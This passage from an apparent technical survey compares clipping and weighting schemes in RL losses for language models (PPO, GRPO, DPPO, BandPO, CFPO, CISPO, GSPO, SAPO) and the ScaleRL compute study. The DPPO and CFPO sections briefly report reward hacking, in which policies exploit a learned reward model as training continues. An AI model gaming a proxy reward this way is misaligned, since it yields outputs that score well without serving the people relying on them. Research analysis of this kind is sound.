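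For the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio and every mask is 1, so the gradient is again the REINFORCE gradient with a baseline. Clipping cannot limit this update, however large the learning rate is.

In the earlier example of ten updates on one wrong answer, clipping stops the model from changing after the first update. The toy model samples C, which has an advantage of −0.3, and the learning rate is 1. The first update lowers C's probability from 0.1 to 0.068, a ratio of 0.68. This is below the clipping bound of 0.8, so the gradient is zero for the other nine updates. The probability of the correct answer, B, ends at 0.29. It would have fallen to 0.23 without clipping, and to 0.09 without either clipping or the ratio weight.

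Clipping kept the later updates from causing harm, but it did not prevent the first one from overshooting, and nothing brings the ratio back from 0.68 to 0.8. The ratio can move further outside the clipping range because other samples still change the same parameters. With Adam, momentum also keeps moving the parameters for several updates after a sample's gradient becomes zero.

### GRPO's objective

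GRPO keeps PPO's clip but gets its advantages from a group of responses instead of a value network. For G responses to a prompt, where response i has |y_i| tokens, it maximises

(1/G) × Σ_i (1/|y_i|) × Σ_t [min(ρ_{i,t} × A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)]

averaged over prompts and sampled groups. A_i is the response's group-normalised advantage, which an earlier section discussed along with the division by response length. The KL term compares the current policy with the reference policy at each token. GRPO puts it in the objective itself, while some PPO systems subtract it from the reward before computing advantages. Many developers now set β to 0 for reasoning tasks, and most of the experiments in this section do so too.

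In the toy example, the group A, A, B, A gives B an advantage of 1.73 and each A an advantage of −0.58. Clipping removes B's gradient once B's probability passes 0.36, which is 1.2 times its starting value. But A's gradient remains until A's probability drops below 0.48, and lowering A's probability raises B's, since the probabilities have to add up to 1. After many tiny gradient steps on this group with β = 0, B's probability ends at about 0.41, a ratio of 1.37.

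### Removing the mask or the ratio weight

Zhang and colleagues tested which use of the ratio keeps training stable, as a weight or in the mask. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Each rollout covered 128 prompts with eight responses each, and they made two updates per rollout using AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. One variant of GRPO kept the mask but replaced the ratio weight with 1, and another kept the weight but removed the mask.

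Over 300 steps, removing the weight barely affected stability and slightly slowed learning. Removing the mask made training unstable. Removing the weight was also harmless in DAPO and in GSPO, which clips one ratio for the whole response.

The weight's small effect is expected here. All ratios are 1 for the first of the two updates. For the second, the mask removes any token whose probability has moved more than 20% in the direction of its advantage, so most remaining weights are close to 1. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about training on much older samples, where ratios are further from 1. Zhang and colleagues also expect the weight to matter more as samples age.

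The mask is not always necessary either. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, reached a final reward of 0.74 normally, 0.71 without the ratio weight and 0.73 without the mask. The proposed explanation is that GRPO depends more on a limit because dividing by the standard deviation makes its updates larger. This can be only a partial explanation, because Adam cancels most of the increase and leaves mainly the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts.

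Zhang and colleagues also tried an objective modelled on GPG, a published method with neither a ratio nor a clip. Training collapsed after 120 to 180 steps in both of their runs, although GPG's developers had reported good results. Adding a strong KL penalty stabilised it. So whether a model can train without any limit on the update seems to depend on the rest of the configuration.

### One update per batch

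If the program makes only one update per rollout, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect. GRPO without a KL penalty is then plain REINFORCE with normalised advantages. Training can still collapse, even though every sample comes from the current policy. When Zhang and colleagues trained this way on Countdown for 800 steps, the reward rose at first and then collapsed, and the policy moved far from the reference. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also got much worse late in training on mathematics problems. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001, the reward on Countdown still collapsed, falling to zero around step 900.

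They attribute the collapse to the missing clip. Their claim that the clip cannot act follows from arithmetic and holds for every model, but their conclusion that training therefore collapses is much less general.

The clip is weak in the stable runs, which is one reason to doubt that it helps. With two updates per rollout, half the updates are free of clipping. The main two-update comparisons also ran for only 500 steps, so they could have collapsed later. But a GRPO run with 16 updates per rollout stayed stable for the full 800 steps, so clipping probably does help in this setup.

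The other reason is that similar training has worked elsewhere, or failed for reasons that didn't require a clip to fix:

- Zheng and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, got their most stable runs on a 30-billion-parameter model from a basic policy gradient with fresh samples, once they corrected for differences between the generation and training software.
- The collapse in *Beyond Precision*, described earlier, also happened with one update per batch, and lowering the learning rate was enough to prevent it.
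- Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with between 1 and 16 updates on the same samples. GRPO became unstable only at around eight. One pass over their 7,500 problems takes just 59 batches, though, so a collapse that needs hundreds of steps might not have had time to appear.

Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and divided by the standard deviation, and they reported no run with a correction for software differences. They did not establish whether Dr. GRPO is stable with one update per batch. Their result is good evidence that training on fresh samples can be unstable, but not that it needs a clip or a substitute for one.

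### Dropping responses the model is already confident in

Their own remedy, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), needs neither the ratio nor the old policy's probabilities. For each response, the program averages the log-probabilities of its tokens under the current policy:

ℓ = (1/T) × Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

The program skips any response with ℓ above −0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 0.86. All other responses contribute an ordinary policy gradient with a ratio weight of 1.

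The motivation is a theorem about how much a change in one probability must change the whole distribution. Moving a token's probability from p to p + δ, for small δ, produces a KL divergence of at least

δ² / (2 × p × (1 − p))

For the same δ, the formula therefore gives a value about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. But the theorem holds the change in probability fixed, while training changes the logits. Raising a token's logit by a small amount s changes its probability by about p × (1 − p) × s. Substituting this for δ in the formula gives p × (1 − p) × s² / 2, which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

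Zhang and colleagues reply that Adam makes an update's size largely independent of the gradient's size. But Adam rescales parameters, not tokens, so a confident token still contributes little compared with the other tokens in its batch. The theorem is a weak argument for the gate, and the experiments are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues compared several rules for dropping responses on Countdown.

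| Responses that the program drops | Result |
|---|---|
| Those above the threshold | stable |
| The same share, chosen at random | collapse within 100 steps |
| Those above the threshold with a positive advantage | collapse |
| Those above the threshold, but only some of the time | collapse, and sooner when more get through |
| Those above the threshold and those with a typical probability below 0.6 | stable, no improvement |

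The third row is the most informative because it points to confident responses that failed. When a response fails, GRPO lowers the probability of all its tokens, including correct steps the model was confident in. On Countdown, the gate dropped 24.7% of all training tokens. About half of these had an advantage of zero and would have had no effect. Nearly all the rest had negative advantages. Dropped tokens from successful responses made up only 1.5% of all training tokens.

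LGPO stayed stable for 800 steps with one update per batch. With several updates per batch, it roughly matched GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. LGPO averaged 26.0 and GRPO 25.5 with the 3B model, and 34.0 and 33.0 with the 1.5B model. LGPO also cut the time for one pass over the data from 3.37 to 2.85 hours. It saves time by not recomputing the old policy's log-probabilities, so the saving would be smaller for a program that reuses the log-probabilities it stored during generation.

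With 16 updates per rollout, LGPO reached a final reward of 0.76 on Countdown, compared with 0.66 for GRPO. This is surprising because LGPO doesn't correct for old samples, and it is good evidence that confident responses were harming training on this task.

Training is sensitive to the threshold. A looser one let training collapse early, and a tighter one limited the reward without preventing eventual instability. The value of −0.15 worked for two models and two tasks, but both models are from the Qwen2.5 family and have at most 3 billion parameters. A model that writes more predictable text, such as code, might need a different value.

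### Why clipping treats rare and common tokens differently

A fixed interval for the ratio lets the probability of a likely token change much more than that of a rare one. Qi and colleagues give two examples. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so with a positive advantage it loses its gradient. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is still inside the interval, so with a negative advantage the next update can push it down further.

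| Change in probability | Ratio | Does PPO remove the gradient? | Total variation | KL(old ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | yes | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | no | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The last two columns assume that all other tokens keep their relative proportions. By either measure of distance, the change PPO still allows is 19 times as large as the one it stops.

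Total variation is half the average of |ρ − 1| over all possible tokens, while PPO checks |ρ − 1| only for the token the model sampled. The upper limit of 1.2 never affects tokens with an old probability above 0.833, since reaching it would require a new probability above 1.

Qi and colleagues tested whether this slows learning by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and switching off clipping for tokens with an old probability below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster than in the unmodified run, where most of the tokens that lost their gradients had probabilities below about 0.15. Removing both clipping limits for rare tokens worked best. Removing only the lower limit gave the fastest start, but performance later dropped. Removing only the upper limit, an extreme form of a technique covered in a later section, sped up learning only a little.

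They also list the tokens that most often lost their gradients in a run with a 4-billion-parameter model. Many are numbers, mathematical symbols or words such as "Wait" and "Since", which they take as a sign that clipping blocks learning about reasoning. The list is weaker evidence than the experiment because frequent tokens would appear in it even if clipping were random, and it does include "the", "of" and the comma. A fair test would compare each token's share of the clipped tokens with its share of all tokens.

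### DPPO: limiting the change in probability

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), Qi and colleagues' method, keeps PPO's mask but changes its condition. The program removes a token's gradient only if both of these are true:

- The ratio has moved in the direction that the advantage favours, so it is above 1 for a positive advantage or below 1 for a negative one.
- The estimated divergence between the old and new distributions at this position is above a threshold δ.

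Computing the exact divergence requires storing the old policy's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. The simplest version of DPPO avoids this by treating the choice as binary, either the sampled token or any other token. The total variation is then |π_θ(y_t) − π_old(y_t)|. This can underestimate the true value because it misses probability that moves between the other tokens. A version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same, so the simplification seems to do little harm.

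In a follow-up to the stability test described earlier, Qi and colleagues looked for the smallest mask that would keep a policy gradient without a trust region from collapsing. They prevented collapse by removing the gradient of tokens that had negative advantages and whose probability had already dropped by 0.5 or more. At most 0.5% of updates met this condition. With a threshold of 0.8, the run collapsed.

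This agrees with the LGPO experiments, even though the two groups used different models, tasks and masks. In both cases, the harm came largely from lowering the probability of tokens that were likely under the model. PPO's lower limit acts on such tokens only after their probability has fallen by a fifth.

Qi and colleagues then trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five configurations, based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two 30-billion-parameter ones. The baseline was GRPO with an upper limit of 1.27. In all five configurations, DPPO learned faster than the baseline and finished with higher scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The baseline collapsed in one.

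These results are strong, but the choice of threshold complicates the explanation. In most of the large runs, the total-variation version of DPPO used δ = 0.2. The drop from 0.99 to 0.80 has a total variation of 0.19, so this version would allow it, as PPO does. The KL version, with δ = 0.05, would stop it. Both versions did well, so much of the gain may come from loosening the constraint on rare tokens rather than tightening it on common ones.

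The second is how the baseline computed its ratios. All methods used the probabilities from the generation software as the old policy. These differ slightly from the training software's probabilities even when the parameters are identical, and for rare tokens a tiny difference can produce a large ratio. Clipping then removes gradients from tokens whose probabilities training hasn't changed, whereas a limit on the absolute difference is barely affected. This is an advantage of DPPO, but it would shrink if the two sets of probabilities matched more closely.

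DPPO also raised the reward faster when the reward came from a learned model instead of an answer checker. After 150 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the reward model's score was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against those of a fixed competitor, the length-corrected win rate rose from 59.4% before training to 80.9% with DPPO and 77.1% with GRPO.

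By step 450, DPPO's reward had climbed to 70.3, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues call this reward hacking, so they report the step-150 results. The better limit on each update made training more efficient at raising the proxy reward but didn't stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

### BandPO: a different interval for every token

BandPO addresses the same problem while keeping PPO's clipped objective. For each sampled token, it computes the smallest and largest ratios possible if the whole distribution stays within a divergence δ of the old one, and uses them as the clipping bounds.

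This looks like an optimisation over the whole vocabulary, but Li and colleagues prove that it has only one unknown. The cheapest way to change one token's probability is to multiply all the others by a common factor. If the token's old probability is p and its ratio is r, that factor must be (1 − rp)/(1 − p) for the probabilities to add up to 1. The divergence then depends only on p and r, and the program solves for the two values of r at which it equals δ. For total variation, the answer is

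1 − δ/p and 1 + δ/p

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1/p. For KL divergence, the program has to find the two ends numerically.

A ratio between 1 − δ/p and 1 + δ/p means that the token's probability has changed by at most δ. With total variation, BandPO therefore removes exactly the same gradients as DPPO's binary version. The same is true with KL divergence if both methods use KL(old‖new), because multiplying the other tokens' probabilities by a common factor makes the binary formula exact. Both papers chose a KL threshold of 0.05. The next table shows how far a token's probability can move in either direction before the token loses its gradient.

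| Old probability | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | Total variation up to 0.15 | KL(old ‖ new) up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00012 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.16 | 0.00002 to 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.92 to 0.99998 |

The KL limit is the strictest of the three for a token with probability 0.99, but it is far looser than the ratio limit for a rare token. Under the KL limit, a token with probability 0.0001 can become almost 500 times more likely before its gradient becomes zero.

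Li and colleagues trained four models on mathematics and tested them on three competitions, with 32 attempts per problem. The table gives the average percentage of correct attempts. "Raised limit" is GRPO with an upper limit of 1.28. "Relaxed" is BandPO with the looser limit restored for likely tokens.

| Model | GRPO | Raised limit | Relaxed | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
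| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 47.4 |

BandPO scores highest in every row. The relaxed version scores 0.2 to 1.5 points lower, which suggests that restraining likely tokens helps, in addition to freeing rare ones. BandPO beats the raised limit by a modest 0.8 to 3.1 points, and this gain depends on the threshold δ. On the 3B model, BandPO scored 20.4 with δ = 0.03 and 20.3 with δ = 0.10, slightly below the raised limit's 20.5. The paper recommends δ = 0.05 based on the same benchmarks it uses for the comparison.

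### Replacing the clip with a penalty

DPPO and BandPO change where the gradient vanishes, but like PPO, they don't pull the policy back once it has gone too far. Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO) does. Çağatan and colleagues took its objective from an earlier method for simulated control tasks:

ρ_t × A_t − (|A_t| / (2ε)) × (ρ_t − 1)²

CFPO's slope with respect to the ratio is A_t − |A_t| × (ρ_t − 1)/ε. This is zero when the ratio reaches 1 + ε for a positive advantage or 1 − ε for a negative one, which is also where PPO's gradient vanishes. Beyond these points, CFPO's slope changes sign. In the toy example, the first update on C overshot to a ratio of 0.68, and PPO did not correct it. CFPO's slope at that point is −0.3 + 0.48 = +0.18, so the next update would raise C's probability, moving the ratio back towards 0.8. The regression losses in the previous section correct an overshoot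 in the same way, but for whole responses instead of single tokens.

The penalty also acts inside the interval. At a ratio of 1.1, it has already halved the slope, so CFPO learns more slowly than GRPO at first, but it allows more reuse of the same samples. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, GRPO collapsed with eight updates on the same samples for the 1.5B and 3B models, and with 16 for the 7B model. CFPO did not collapse with eight updates for any of the three models, but it broke down with 16 for the 1.5B and 7B models. The two methods had similar accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems. On easier school problems, CFPO did worse with the 1.5B and 7B models, which more often left answers incomplete or switched to another language.

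A related test separated two ways of getting more updates from a rollout. Splitting the rollout into as many as eight smaller batches did not by itself cause GRPO to collapse, but reusing all the samples about eight times did. Combining moderate amounts of both could also cause collapse.

Çağatan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a learned reward model, using RLOO advantages with either PPO's clip or the quadratic penalty. With the clip, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Raw win rates on AlpacaEval were close, at 18.2% with the clip and 17.1% with the penalty, but correcting for length lowered them to 7.3% and 11.3%, respectively. On a test of following precise instructions, the score fell from 59.6 before training to 47.0 with the clip and 55.6 with the penalty.

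They interpret this as evidence that clipping encourages reward hacking. A simpler explanation is that CFPO learns more slowly, so its model had moved less far from the starting model by the end of training. Comparing the two methods at equal reward, or at equal distance from the starting model, would distinguish between these explanations.

CFPO can't prevent the collapse that occurred when GRPO was run with one update per batch. With one update per batch, every ratio is 1, so the penalty and its slope are both zero and CFPO's objective has the same gradient as GRPO's.

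## Truncated weights and whole-response ratios: CISPO and GSPO

PPO, GRPO and DPPO decide token by token which gradients to remove. CISPO, introduced by the Chinese company MiniMax in mid-2025, instead keeps every token's gradient and only caps its weight. GSPO, introduced around the same time by Alibaba's Qwen team, computes one ratio for the whole response and keeps or drops all its tokens together. For the first update after a rollout, both methods give the same gradient as GRPO except for how they average over tokens.

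### CISPO: a cap on the weight

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, introduces CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling). In early experiments with GRPO, the model failed to learn long chains of reasoning, and MiniMax traced the problem to clipping. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" were rare under the starting model. MiniMax made 16 updates per rollout, and the first tended to push these words' ratios past the upper limit, so they contributed nothing to the later updates. Raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, helped less in this setup.

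For a group of responses with T tokens in total, CISPO maximises

(1/T) × Σ_i Σ_t sg(min(ρ_{i,t}, c)) × A_i × log π_θ(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})

where c is the cap and sg, for "stop-gradient", tells the program to treat the weight as a constant when differentiating. The gradient is therefore

(1/T) × Σ_i Σ_t min(ρ_{i,t}, c) × A_i × ∇log π_θ(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})

Up to the cap, this is the gradient of the unclipped surrogate objective. Above the cap, the weight stays at c. Without the stop-gradient, an objective of min(ρ, c) × A would have zero gradient above the cap, as PPO's does. The cap biases the gradient slightly but reduces its noise. CISPO's general form also allows a lower limit on the ratio, but MiniMax did not use one.

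CISPO is looser than PPO in most cases, but it is stricter for tokens with negative advantages that have become more likely, because its cap applies to them too. The cap has no effect when a ratio falls, so in the earlier example of ten updates on the wrong answer C, CISPO gives the same result as unclipped importance weighting.

MiniMax compared the methods on Qwen2.5-32B, using DAPO's mathematics data. CISPO matched DAPO's score on the 2024 AIME competition in half as many training steps, but the test covers only one model and one competition.

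### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, start from the principle that the unit of the objective should match the unit of the reward. Since the reward applies to a whole response, they give the response a single ratio:

s_i = (π_θ(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x))^(1/|y_i|)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, or equivalently the exponential of their average logarithm. GSPO then applies PPO's clip to this one number:

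(1/G) × Σ_i min(s_i × A_i, clip(s_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i)

To find the gradient, we can use ∇s = s × ∇log s. Since log s is the average log-ratio of the tokens, a response that isn't clipped contributes

s_i × A_i × (1/|y_i|) × Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})

GSPO gives every token in a response the same weight. The exponent divides by length, so GSPO, like GRPO, tends to penalise long wrong answers less per token. GSPO-token, a variant for tasks with several turns, allows different advantages for different tokens.

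The exponent makes the ratio far less noisy. In the earlier example, where each token's odds shift from 50–50 to 55–45, the square of the plain product over 1,000 tokens averages about 21,000. The geometric mean is typically 0.995 and varies by about 0.003 between responses.

It also means that s is no longer the importance weight for the response. If s is 1.001 for a response of 1,000 tokens, the response has become 2.7 times more likely. This is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' presentation of GSPO as a return to the principle of importance sampling. They also criticize GRPO too strongly when they say that a token's ratio cannot correct for the change in policy because it rests on a single sample from each context. A single weighted sample is correct on average, and the gradient is averaged over the batch. GRPO's ratios do leave out the changed probabilities of the preceding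 tokens, as *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, but GSPO's ratio doesn't correct for them either.

The experiments in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggest that GSPO's benefit comes from its clip. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, learning curves with and without the weight s mostly overlapped. One would expect this because Zheng and colleagues clip at 0.9997 and 1.0004, and multiplying by a ratio near that range changes almost nothing.

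### Weights for a four-token response

Suppose a response has four tokens with ratios of 1.05, 0.95, 6 and 0.7. The third token could be a "Wait" that used to be rare. The product of the ratios is 4.19, and its fourth root is s = 1.43. The table shows each token's weight on ∇log π_θ, before any division by length.

| Method | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.05, 0.95, 0, 0.7 | −1.05, −0.95, −6, 0 |
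| CISPO, cap of 5 | 1.05, 0.95, 5, 0.7 | −1.05, −0.95, −5, −0.7 |
| GSPO, 0.9997 to 1.0004 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.43, −1.43, −1.43, −1.43 |

If the response succeeded, PPO drops "Wait" from the gradient, CISPO gives it the largest weight of the four tokens, and GSPO drops the whole response. If the response failed, GSPO keeps all four tokens, because the response has become more likely and the negative advantage pushes its probability back down.

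One token has less influence in a longer response, but a single ratio of 6 still adds 1.79 to the sum of log-ratios. If nothing else changes, that is enough to drop any successful response shorter than about 4,500 tokens. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* criticises GSPO for discarding tokens with moderate ratios along with the outlier, and also for the opposite fault of letting large changes cancel. If the fourth ratio were 0.167 instead of 0.7, s would be 0.999. With a positive advantage, GSPO would then treat the response as almost unchanged, even though one token has become six times more likely and another six times less likely. *HISPO* (2026) proposes a compromise that divides the response into segments.

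In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GSPO's clipping discarded about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO's, yet GSPO learned faster. They conclude that GRPO's gradients are noisy. Another possible explanation is that GSPO's narrow limits drop many responses once the policy has moved, which makes the later updates on a rollout smaller and safer.

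The paper's other argument for GSPO concerns mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In the 48-layer model used in its experiments, about 10% of the experts selected for the same response were different after each update. This makes individual token ratios jump, while the average over a response moves much less. GRPO trained normally only when the program recorded the old policy's routing and reused it, which GSPO did not require.

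### The ScaleRL study

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published comparison of these losses in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on one 8-billion-parameter model and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 768 responses, 16 to each of 48 prompts. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same set.

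To compare methods, they fitted a curve to these pass rates:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation used so far and R₀ is the initial pass rate. A is the ceiling that the run approaches, not an advantage as elsewhere. C_mid is the computation at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Because A is separate from B and C_mid, a method can learn quickly and still have a low ceiling.

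Khatri and colleagues first changed one choice at a time in a GRPO-like baseline and ran each version for about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which uses CISPO. They then undid one choice at a time and ran each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Three repeats of the full recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, so the researchers treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

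The fitted values for ScaleRL are A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours, which put the curve at 70% of its total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, 90% by 8,000 and 97% by 16,000. Predictions from the first 8,000 hours closely matched the rest of the run, but there was little gain left to predict. The same is true of the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, which had made 93% of its gain, according to its fitted curve, by the 50,000-hour point where the extrapolation began. Ceilings from the first stage are much less certain, because those runs stopped while scores were still rising steeply, and the error margin of 0.02 comes from the longer runs.

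### How the losses compared

In the first stage, GSPO and CISPO both reached substantially higher ceilings than the DAPO loss, which is GRPO's clip with a separate upper limit. CISPO was marginally ahead of GSPO late in training. In the second stage, replacing CISPO with the DAPO loss changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error. The two losses still differed in efficiency, measured by B, which was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO when all the curves were given the same ceiling.

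The precision of the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits, shows the same pattern. *MiniMax-M1* had traced a mismatch between the probabilities in generation and in training to this layer. Computing the layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the two sets from about 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward grew only after this change. When Khatri and colleagues made the same change to their baseline, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing the change from the full recipe made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama-4 Scout.

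Khatri and colleagues name the loss and the precision among their most important decisions. The second stage supports a narrower claim, that either change can repair a weak configuration but adds little to a good one. They have better evidence for their argument that both should be kept for robustness. The DAPO loss was sensitive to its upper clip limit, and the performance ceiling first rose and then fell as they raised that limit. CISPO performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8. This may be because the caps rarely applied, since a token has to become at least four times as likely before even the lowest one takes effect.

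GSPO was insensitive to the exact values of its limits only when they were of the right order of magnitude. Values around 0.004 and 0.005 worked well, but those from the GSPO paper did not. Khatri and colleagues computed the ratio s using the generation software's probabilities and samples up to eight updates old. Both move s away from 1, which could explain why wider limits worked better.

Their paper prints GSPO's ratio as π_train(y)/π_gen(y), omitting the exponent 1/|y| that the GSPO paper includes. Their experiments probably did use the exponent, because limits of 0.004 would otherwise make no sense. Without it, a successful response of 10,000 tokens would lose its gradient as soon as its total probability had risen by 0.4%.

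Several GSPO runs diverged partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the 8-billion-parameter runs but not the Scout runs, and a search for bugs found none. This contradicts the GSPO paper's claim that the method fundamentally solves the instability of mixture-of-experts models.

A comparison on one model and one kind of task can show that the loss matters under some conditions, and that a lead at 4,000 GPU-hours may not last to 16,000, but it can't establish which loss is best in general. How much DAPO's clip harms performance, for example, depends on how many useful tokens are rare at the start, which differs between models. Khatri and colleagues also trained on mathematics and code together, and on Scout, and both runs followed the same type of curve. But both used the ScaleRL recipe, so they test the curve rather than the ranking of losses. All the rewards came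 from automatic checkers, and the scores are pass rates on problems like those in training, so the study doesn't show how the losses behave when a policy can exploit the reward.

### Training without a trust region

*MiniMax-M1* describes CISPO as abandoning the trust region. Qi and colleagues object to this, calling CISPO's solution heuristic because it keeps applying gradients no matter how far the policy has moved.

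Their stability test supports the objection, because the estimator that collapsed, an importance-weighted policy gradient, is almost the same as CISPO with a high cap. Late in training, MiniMax also found that the later parts of responses became garbled when it extended the maximum response length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. MiniMax attributed this to failed responses, which grew longer faster than successful ones and concentrated negative gradients near the end. Its remedies included stopping repetitive responses early, changing how the loss averages over tokens, and lowering both the cap and the limit on the gradient norm.

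CISPO trained stably for 100,000 GPU-hours within the ScaleRL recipe. It also delayed instability when used on its own. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, compared with about 5,000 for DAPO with a better upper limit and 7,000 for CISPO. The baseline's instability coincided with a growing share of responses that hit the length limit, so it may have had little to do with the trust region.

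These results are compatible if CISPO relies on other training settings to keep updates small. ScaleRL used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, samples at most eight updates old and a 32-bit output layer. A developer who reuses samples more or trains at a higher learning rate has less reason to expect the same stability. MiniMax's general formula includes an optional mask identical to PPO's, so adding a limit back is easy.

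The strongest evidence against CISPO comes from *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained models, mainly Qwen3-4B, on multi-turn tasks such as online shopping, household chores in a text-based world and the puzzle game Sokoban. They first trained each model on its own successful attempts and then tuned each method separately. Tolerant clipping, their term for CISPO and the soft-clipping method SAPO, led to collapse, while models trained with GSPO improved steadily.

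Their version of CISPO may differ from MiniMax's. In their formula, the weight for a negative advantage cannot fall below 1 − ε_low. If this floor is 0.8 and a token has already dropped to a hundredth of its old probability, the update keeps pushing it down with a weight of 0.8. MiniMax's version has no floor, so the weight would be 0.01. Both LGPO and DPPO became stable by removing gradients that lower the probability of likely tokens, so such a floor could well be harmful.

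### SAPO: a gradual limit

Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization, or SAPO, also comes from the Qwen team. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, replace the clip with a smooth curve, so that a token's gradient fades as its ratio moves away from 1. Each token contributes f(ρ) × A to the objective, with

f(ρ) = (4/τ) × σ(τ × (ρ − 1))

where σ is the logistic function and the temperature τ controls how quickly the gradient fades. With p = σ(τ × (ρ − 1)), the weight on ∇log π_θ is 4 × p × (1 − p) × ρ × A. The next table gives the weights for an advantage of +1 and τ = 1, the value Gao and colleagues use for positive advantages.

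| Ratio | PPO, 0.8 to 1.2 | CISPO, cap of 5 | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.26 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.16 |

SAPO's weight rises until the ratio is about 2, then falls towards zero. SAPO is therefore much more permissive than PPO for moderate changes, but unlike CISPO it gives almost no weight to tokens that have become ten times more likely. It hardly restrains falling probabilities, because with a temperature near 1 the factor 4 × p × (1 − p) stays above 0.76 even as the ratio approaches zero.

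Gao and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics, with four updates per rollout. SAPO stayed stable for longer than GSPO and GRPO and reached higher scores, although Gao and colleagues acknowledge that every method may eventually become unstable. GSPO collapsed early, which is odd because the GSPO paper reports stable training of a model from the same base, and Gao and colleagues say they used the same settings. The two groups share several members, so they probably knew how to use GSPO. The starting checkpoint or the math problems used for training may have differed.

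Gao and colleagues also claim that training is most stable when negative advantages have a slightly higher temperature than positive ones. They set τ to 1.05 for negative advantages, and report significant instability at 0.95. Such a large effect is surprising, because at a ratio of 1.2, changing τ from 1 to 1.05 reduces the weight by only about 0.1%, and most of the ratios they measured are much closer to 1. Differences between runs unrelated to temperature could explain the result, and repeating each setting several times would be a simple test.

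Tuning by Wang and colleagues also complicates the idea that SAPO collapses because its gradient fades too slowly. Raising the temperature makes the gradient fade faster, but going from 1 to 2 lowered the success rate by almost 10 percentage points, and going to 3 lowered it by another 9. The exact shape of the curve seems to matter less. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) compared the logistic function with three alternatives, and none of the four was consistently best. Scores ranged from 82.2 to 82.8 on one benchmark and from 55.8 to 57.8 on another.

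### What developers report using

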